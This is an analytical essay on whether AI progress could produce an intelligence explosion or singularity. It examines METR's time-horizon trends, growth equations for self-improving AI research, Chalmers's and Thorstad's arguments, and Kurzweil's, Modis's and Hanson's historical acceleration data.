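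Ord thinks the time horizon behaves much like the time between mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

An author at METR thinks there is a good argument that an AI system with fully general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, in which case horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. But there is little evidence about how much faster. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing one parameter that controls this growth can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

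Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. The date on which a system first does a particular thing, such as beating the world chess champion, is the same on any scale that preserves the ranking. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity on a certain date, so does the other. The time between mistakes and the percentage of correct answers are not similar, because the percentage can't exceed 100.

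Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale, even when two measures are closely related. For example, e^(*t*²) grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm, *t*², grows more slowly than an exponential. So a forecaster who says that progress in AI is "superexponential" has to say which scale they mean.

Extrapolation has the same weakness, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose the leading horizon is 4 hours one year and 8 hours the next. Four years after that, it would be 24 hours if it grew by 4 hours a year, or 128 hours if it doubled each year. We can't choose between these projections from two points alone. A longer series can help, and METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is a good reason to use an exponential for this measure over that period,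 but we can't assume that other measures follow the same curve.

### The early part of an S-curve

Even on a fixed scale, a curve that fits past growth may not fit future growth. The physicist Theodore Modis objected to Kurzweil's forecasts, arguing that growth that looks exponential at first often turns out to be S-shaped. According to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student project at Stanford, his examples included world population and oil production, both of which grew explosively and then slowed. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore himself said in 2005 that such growth couldn't go on forever.

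The slowdown is hard to detect early. In the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of its starting value, and at 20% it is 80%. The original estimate of METR's doubling time had a margin of error of about 19% either way, so a similar estimate could easily miss the slowdown until the quantity was a fifth of the way to its ceiling. The quantity would then reach half its ceiling in only two of the original doubling times, or about seven months at the pace of November 2026.

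Early data don't show where growth will level off. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and with only the left side of the curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Modis's objection is therefore a strong argument against extending an exponential indefinitely, but a weak one against extending it for a few years. A ceiling ten doublings away would allow growth by a factor of 1,024, which would take three years at 3.6 months per doubling. To make a forecast from the objection, a critic has to explain what sets the ceiling. Ord lists several possibilities, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Some of these might stop progress well below the limits of intelligence itself, and a new kind of chip or algorithm might get around others.

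### Trends that depend on growing inputs

A trend can also slow down because an input that drives it stops growing. Ord notes, for example, that sustaining Moore's law took increasing amounts of labor and capital, so the number of transistors on a chip would not have kept doubling regularly with a fixed number of engineers.

Progress in AI has depended on growth in computing power, or "compute", and on better algorithms, which get more from the same compute. Forecasters multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". If each year developers use four times as much compute and better algorithms make each unit three times as useful, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The table shows two possibilities if compute stops growing, using illustrative round numbers.

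| Case | Growth per year | Growth over three years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms both improve | 12× | 1,728× | 2.8 years |
| Compute frozen, algorithms unaffected | 3× | 27× | 6.3 years |
| Compute frozen, algorithms slow down | 1.5× | 3.4× | 17 years |

The last row is included because the two inputs may not be independent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it possible that many improvements in algorithms only appear, or only help, when developers train larger models. If so, progress in algorithms would also slow if training compute stopped growing. Davidson counts METR's claim that there were no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so freezing it could slow their work.

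The numbers in the first row are roughly realistic for the recent past. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms had about the same effect as a further threefold increase in compute each year. Both rates may have changed since.

A graph of effective compute doesn't show how much compute and algorithms each contributed. A twelvefold trend could come from sixfold growth in compute and a twofold improvement in algorithms, in which case freezing compute would leave only the twofold improvement. When two inputs have always risen together, a forecaster needs separate evidence about each, such as experiments that train old and new algorithms with the same compute. A single-dimension model doesn't separate the inputs, so its one curve seems to rise on its own, although it may be rising because companies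 spend more every year.

### Forecasting without a theory

The usual reply is that people can forecast well from a trend even if nobody fully understands it. Moore's law held for about forty years, and people could plan around it without knowing how engineers would make the next generation of chips, as long as the causes of the trend persisted.

METR's trend has also held up better than predictions that it would level off. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used it to predict the leading horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra guessed 24 because progress might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra revisited the prediction in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours. METR's tasks had changed by then, so the comparison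 isn't exact, but the old trend seems to have been too slow.

A forecaster still has to decide which part of the trend to extend. Kwa and colleagues expected AI systems to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon has to double about 2.6 more times to reach that length. That would happen around September 2027 at the recent pace, or around May 2028 at the average pace from 2019 to 2025.

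Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted these subjects. Computers can easily check the answers, so the subjects suit reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Progress didn't accelerate in the same way on a fourth measure, a machine-learning test without outside tools, although there was less data for it. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress may not speed up in the same way on work that is hard to check.

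A trend that predicts METR's measure well can still be a poor guide to other measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from tasks that no system could complete. If more than a fifth of even the shortest tasks were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, and a fixed share of impossible tasks doesn't obviously explain the slower growth.

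Extending a trend works least well for an intelligence explosion, the event that singularity forecasters care about most. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind the trend, with help from growing amounts of compute. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over that research, so the causes of progress would change. Growth could continue as before, speed up or run into a new limit. A forecaster needs a model of how AI systems' abilities affect how fast they improve to say which would happen.

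## Models in which intelligence drives its own growth

The simplest model of how AI systems' abilities affect their own improvement is a single equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*.

*A* is the capability of AI systems, and the left side is the speed at which it grows. The constant *k* sets the general pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly capability affects the speed of further progress. If *r* is 0, capability has no effect. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, and if *r* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples it.

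When *A* is twice as large, the next doubling requires twice as big an increase, but progress is 2^*r* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. In the table, *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 5,120 years | 10,230 years | Never |
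| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 187 years | 620 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 13.4 years | 100 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 3.6 years | 50 years | Year 100 |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 days | 9.99 years | Year 10 |

Growth is exponential when *r* is 1 and hyperbolic when it is higher. Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls but growth never stops, because the equation has no ceiling. Ord regards this endless growth as a byproduct of the formula, since real improvement could stall completely.

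It would be hard to tell from early data whether *r* was 0.9 or 1.1, because the first doubling takes about seven years in both cases, with a difference of only half a year. But only the curve for 1.1 reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Why improvement might speed up

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that corresponds to *r* = 2. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems then take over the work of making computers faster. These researchers run on the new computers, so they work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes half a year, and the total is

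2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and in the model their speed becomes infinite 34 hours later.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls this a speed explosion. In principle it could happen without an intelligence explosion, because the researchers would get faster but not necessarily smarter. If they also made each generation 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would go to infinity by year 4. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process before then.

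Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, proposed a more general formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If an AI system designs its own improvements, its optimization power might increase in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. With constant recalcitrance, growth would then be exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, so each unit of improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

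Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance with past progress in computing. If computers' capability doubled every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, the effort per unit of improvement must have fallen as 1/*I*. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects both assumptions. Economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make a computer twice as intelligent.

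The point about effort is correct, but it barely weakens Bostrom's model. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, assuming one doubling every two years. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, and twice the effort had meant twice the progress, *r* would have been about 1.8, still well above 1. Thorstad's second point is a stronger objection, because explosive growth in the number of transistors need not mean explosive growth in intelligence.

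In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment the central unknown. These returns are how much more intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms, and how much more it can gain by reinvesting the gain. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. It would die out if this factor was below 1 and grow if it was above 1. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

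He then describes three possibilities for AI:

- In a "fizzle", the returns are too low to sustain growth, because each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. No single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
- In an "explosion", one system improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without having to wait for new chip factories.

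Yudkowsky defends the third possibility, partly with evidence from human evolution. He also argues that people reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers but could never make their own brains larger or faster, while an AI system could do both.

### A model of AI research

To estimate *r*, researchers have borrowed a model of how people produce ideas. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems could cause an explosion by improving algorithms and data once they fully automate AI research. Models of this process usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

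d*A*/d*t* = *p* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

For AI, *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. *L* is the amount of research labor, and *p* is a productivity constant. The other two symbols represent obstacles to research.

- *λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they repeat some of each other's work and have to spend time coordinating.
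- *β* (beta) allows for ideas that get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^*β*.

When AI systems do all the research, the amount of labor is the available computing power, *C*, times the efficiency of the software. Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *p* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If *C* stays constant, this is the original power-law equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is hyperbolic when *λ* is greater than *β*. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which makes progress 2^*λ* times as fast, but it also makes further percentage gains 2^*β* times as hard. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer.

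Researchers usually estimate the ratio *λ*/*β*, which they also call *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Both versions of *r* pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but they otherwise differ.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) cite one analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and another that found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. They report their own estimates for software in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change. They used the number of tests to measure effort and converted gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing power. They estimated a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true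 value could plausibly be above or below 1.

The middle estimates were above 1 in four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. None of these results was statistically significant. Each relied on a single average growth rate and used the number of published authors as a rough measure of effort. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning also measured how efficiently systems learn, while the model is based on how efficiently they run. Estimates for the whole US economy were much lower, at about 0.25 to 0.32.

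Epoch AI concludes that software alone could produce hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence for this isn't strong. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which may make such growth look more likely than it is. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

A ratio above 1 isn't enough to predict how far an explosion would go before reaching a limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress, which came from both computing power and software, but the explosion would have to produce the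 same progress through software alone.

In this model, the amount of AI labor explodes. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it may set a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also use some of their effort to become more intelligent. But he notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

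In the power-law equation, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord's example of a quantity whose exponent itself grows exponentially is an exception. It follows the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*.

Here the percentage growth rate is the logarithm of *A*. If *A* starts high enough to grow, this rate keeps rising, and *A* eventually overtakes any exponential. But its doubling times shrink too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period. They eventually shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum has no limit. Solomonoff's doubling times shrink much faster and add up to only four years.

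For any equation of the form d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the time needed to reach infinity is

*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting value of *A* to infinity.

There is a finite-time singularity if *f*(*A*) is always positive and this integral is finite. The test depends on the whole future course of *f*(*A*), so measurements from a short period can't settle whether there will be a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation.

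Ord suggests that *A* × log *A* could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity grows in proportion to log *A*, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Even slightly more duplicated effort or slightly harder ideas could make growth slower than the equation predicts.

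Growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once the model includes the time it takes to build each AI system. In the equations above, every tiny gain immediately speeds up further progress. A real AI system can't help build its successor until developers have finished training it. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of this loop the "generation time".

If each loop takes six months and increases *A* by *A*², *A* grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite on every date because only finitely many loops have taken place. In the matching continuous equation, *A* reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

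A singularity requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink toward zero fast enough. The table shows how long a given number of loops would take if the first takes a year.

| Length of loop number *n* | 10 loops | 1,000 loops | 1 million loops | Infinitely many loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | No finite time |
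| 1/*n* years | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 14.4 years | No finite time |
| 1/*n*² years | 1.55 years | 1.64 years | 1.64 years | 1.64 years |
| Half the previous loop | 2.00 years | 2.00 years | 2.00 years | 2 years |

Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the loop times have a finite sum and *A* grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. If the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* years, even multiplying *A* by 2^*A* each time won't produce a singularity, but if it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, adding only 1/*n* to *A* each time will.

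The Chicago reactor shows how much a delay can slow growth even without a singularity. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6% of its neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction needed them to keep growing. The reaction doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. The quickest loops only redesign the software around an AI model, and he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. If the generation time reaches a minimum and each loop increases *A* by a constant percentage, growth settles into an exponential. He therefore considers the following phases plausible:

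1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten the loop. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The loop can't get much shorter. Capability keeps growing exponentially, but much faster than when people did the research.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A forecaster who saw only the second phase might fit a hyperbola to it and wrongly predict a singularity. But an explosion could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

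### The case for superintelligence

These equations work out what follows from a given strength of feedback. Chalmers argues that the feedback will in fact be strong enough to produce superintelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. An AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

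1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Every premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be a defeater.

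He supports the first premise with two arguments. If the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to copy how it works in a computer. And since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it faster by design.

The second premise depends on how people create AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. A perfect copy of a brain would be no smarter than the original. Chalmers thinks machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

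For the third premise, he turns Good's argument into a chain of successors that eventually reaches AI++. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the chain takes 49 steps, so the growth doesn't have to continue forever.

The chain relies on the assumption that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and admits that it could fail. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, all the improvements together raise intelligence by only about 21%. The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, since steps that look proportional on one scale may not look proportional on its logarithm.

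The argument so far relies on a general scale of intelligence, but Chalmers shows how to do without one. An ability, *G*, will explode, absent defeaters, if it improves itself and people can create systems that have more of it than they do. *G* improves itself if systems with more of it can create systems with proportionally more again. Any other ability, *H*, will explode too if a large enough increase in *G* always brings some increase in *H*. For example, *G* could be programming ability and *H* a particular kind of reasoning.

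This avoids having to choose weights for different abilities, but leaves the question of which abilities would rise with *G*. Chalmers finds it more plausible that science would improve along with design ability than that happiness would. The link doesn't have to be direct, since a good designer could create happy systems without being happy itself. Chalmers expects enough abilities to be linked to make an explosion interesting, but leaves open how strong the links are.

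The version of Chalmers's argument with *G* and *H* answers objections about ability dimensions better than objections about growth factors. Chalmers counts resource shortages among the possible defeaters, and his conclusion only describes what happens when there are no defeaters. It is therefore still technically true if a lack of energy or money stops the process. Anyone using the argument as a forecast has to show separately that the machines will have the resources they need.

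### Can the growth last?

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that AI could approach the human level. He mainly disputes the third premise, especially the claim that growth will continue through many rounds.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show what happens after dozens of rounds of improvement. The example also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, and many people more intelligent than Turing may have been worse at designing computers.

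Chalmers could reply to the last point by making design ability the self-improving *G*. But then Turing is no longer a good example, because early computers had no obvious ability to design anything. Modern AI systems that write software and help with AI research are better evidence that such a loop can start, though they haven't yet shown that it can continue for 49 steps.

Thorstad's most general objection to proportionality is that ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. Even a small decline in productivity could become large over many rounds.

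One comment under *Summary*, an online summary of Thorstad's paper, points out that growth can accelerate even if every improvement is harder than the last, as long as the effective amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. In Jones's equation, a positive *β* likewise slows progress but prevents hyperbolic growth only if it is at least as large as *λ*. Thorstad's examples are therefore a good reason to doubt that proportionality is automatic, but we still need estimates of *β* and *λ* for AI research.

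Thorstad also expects physical limits and bottlenecks to interrupt the chain. The smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide, and if a tenth of a program's running time stays the same, speeding up the rest can make the program at most ten times as fast. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to them. This reasonably answers the claim that human intelligence is near the maximum, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck along the way.

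Another objection is that the forecast requires intelligence to grow exponentially or faster through several orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and wants correspondingly strong evidence. A commenter on *Summary* asks why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. The reply is that a short period of acceleration may not amount to a break in history, just as two centuries of rapid population growth did not.

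They partly disagree about what "sustained" means. If each loop took an hour, 49 loops would take about two days, so a brief burst could still produce a large gain in intelligence. If people lose control of events as soon as machines become somewhat smarter than they are, a few loops might be enough for that to happen. Thorstad's objection is strongest against forecasts of machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and weaker against forecasts that require only a modest lead.

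Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This evidence is weakened by its dependence on how performance is measured, since linear growth in chess ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. But Thorstad can fairly ask those who forecast an explosion which scale of intelligence supports their forecast.

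Another reply is that much more AI labor could matter even if no individual system became smarter. A comment under *Summary* argues that if the cost of a year's worth of AI research falls quickly enough, total research could grow hyperbolically. This growth could later raise intelligence, but it would be important even if it didn't. This reply avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but its conclusion is weaker. A million researchers of human ability might still fail at something that one much better mind could do, and they would get in each other's way. With *λ* at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast.

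## Evolution as an accelerating curve

AI systems have helped with AI research for only a few years, which is too short a record to show how far their improvement could accelerate. Some forecasters instead place the evolution of life, human history and computing on one curve, and argue that its acceleration will continue with AI.

### The law of accelerating returns

In the best-known form of this argument, the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil claims that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the most capable products of earlier stages. In his examples, DNA let organisms record the results of evolutionary experiments, brains and thumbs let one species make tools, and engineers now use computers to design better computers.

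Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new one to take over as the old one levels off, so that successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. In computing, he counts integrated circuits as the fifth such technology, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

He expected growth to be faster than exponential because the doubling time had itself been shrinking. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. In his model, computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. That loop alone produces exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, which grows exponentially on its own schedule and makes the growth rate rise exponentially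 too. The result is doubly exponential growth. (The solution he prints has *t*² in the exponent, which is slower, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

This model has no finite-time singularity because spending depends only on the date, so the growth rate is finite on every date. Kurzweil assumes that spending will keep rising, which makes growth faster than exponential. If spending leveled off, his equations would give ordinary exponential growth.

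Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which would make progress in the 21st century about a thousand times that of the 20th. He also writes that the world would make 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate in 14 years, and another 20 in the next 7. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* continues the halving until, about 27 years on, a step takes only eight hours. Progress would become infinite after 28 years in that series, but the series doesn't follow from a rate that doubles every decade. With that rate, the successive steps would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, and their total would grow without limit as more steps were added.

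### How a list of milestones makes a straight line

Kurzweil's main historical evidence is a plot called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, such as the first mammals, stone tools, writing, printing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten.

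The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the next milestone, complex cells, but only 14 years passed between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Each gap is about half the time from the earlier milestone to the publication of Kurzweil's book.

Recent points have to be low on this plot, because an event that happened 30 years ago can't have been followed by a 100-year gap. Old points could also be low if the list included many old events close together, but people who compile such lists leave most of those out.

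Suppose a town has put up one public building every ten years for 1,280 years, all equally important. A local historian picks eight to illustrate the town's history, favoring recent buildings because more is known about them.

| Years ago | Years to the next building on the historian's list | Years to the next building in the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 640 | 10 |
| 640 | 320 | 10 |
| 320 | 160 | 10 |
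| 160 | 80 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | None yet | None yet |

On Kurzweil's axes, the historian's list makes a straight rising line, even though the town has never built faster. The full list would make a flat line. A historian working 640 years ago could have drawn the same rising line, ending in their own time.

If each gap between milestones is half the one before, infinitely many milestones fit before today. Taken literally, the line therefore describes hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity on the day someone drew up the list, rather than the doubly exponential growth Kurzweil expects. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly reports that the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the singularity was happening now. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have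 made the same plot in 1800 and found that it was happening then.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replies that extending a straight line on a logarithmic time axis is invalid, and that the plot shows only that change accelerated in the past. The first point is right, but the town's list produces the same line without any acceleration, so the plot is weak evidence even of past acceleration.

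Kurzweil also says that the pattern doesn't depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources show it. But if everyone who compiles a list knows more about recent times, their agreement doesn't remove the bias. The lists also weren't independent. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, had collected them for his own research. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) explains that one list arrived without dates, which Modis added himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

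The milestones also lack a common unit. The plot gives one point to the whole class of mammals and one to the personal computer. Yudkowsky points out in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that biologists can't easily supply a unit even for living things. He cites the biologist George Williams's observation that the "simple" liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog's. The fluke swims, burrows into a snail, reproduces there in two different forms, swims again, and waits on a blade of grass for a sheep to eat it.

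Hindsight also affects the choice of milestones. Kurzweil's list includes the Cambrian explosion, when the main groups of animals appeared more than 500 million years ago. Yudkowsky recalls that one side in a debate among biologists said these groups differed much less then than their descendants do now, so the split looks like a great event partly because of what came later.

Even if someone solved these problems, a single accelerating curve might not cover the whole history of the universe. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) finds that the growth of complexity slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang.

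### The same kind of data with a slowdown

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) used milestones to argue against a singularity. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone adds twice as much complexity if the next one comes in half the time. Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen lists of milestones. He preferred the S-curve, and concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would.

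In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that the exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve put the next one around 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, and his next paper dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. That paper combines AI, big data and social media into one milestone, so AI counts only once, however fast it improves. The next milestone isn't due until about 2050.

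That next paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), lists 14 milestones, starting with the control of fire. The last four gaps between them are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. No gap on the list is longer than the one before it, so the predicted slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the data. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the first 13 values, and it peaks just after them, at milestone 13.7. The decline he predicts is therefore as much an extrapolation as Kurzweil's continued acceleration.

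Modis also answers Kurzweil's point about chains of S-curves. In *There will be no singularity extended* (2011), he agrees that a new curve can start where an old one ends, but says that periods of slow growth separate them. However, if the curves overlap enough that a new technology is already growing quickly when the old one levels off, total growth need not slow down.

### Hanson's growth modes

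A better test of acceleration uses one quantity that can be estimated for the whole period. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses world economic output over the past two million years. The early figures come from population estimates, since most people lived near subsistence until the last few centuries. Hanson models this history as a sequence of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, and adds an earlier mode for the growth of animal brains.

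| Mode | What grew | Doubling time | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | The largest brain of any animal | 34 million years | About 16 |
| Hunting | World output, mostly through population | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | World output, mostly through population | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | World output, through population and income | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 |

World output has recently doubled about every 15 years. Hanson's model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry because it represents the Industrial Revolution as a slow transition that was still under way when he wrote.

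Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola missed by 10% and went to infinity in 2004. It also has more adjustable parameters than the hyperbola, which makes the comparison less decisive. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that modern growth could result from continuous acceleration or from a new growth mode.

The recent past fits a steady growth mode better than an accelerating curve. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson notes that the world economy grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003. If the rate of technical progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil estimates, the rate would have risen about 40-fold over those years. Either progress did not accelerate that much, or very little of the acceleration reached economic output.

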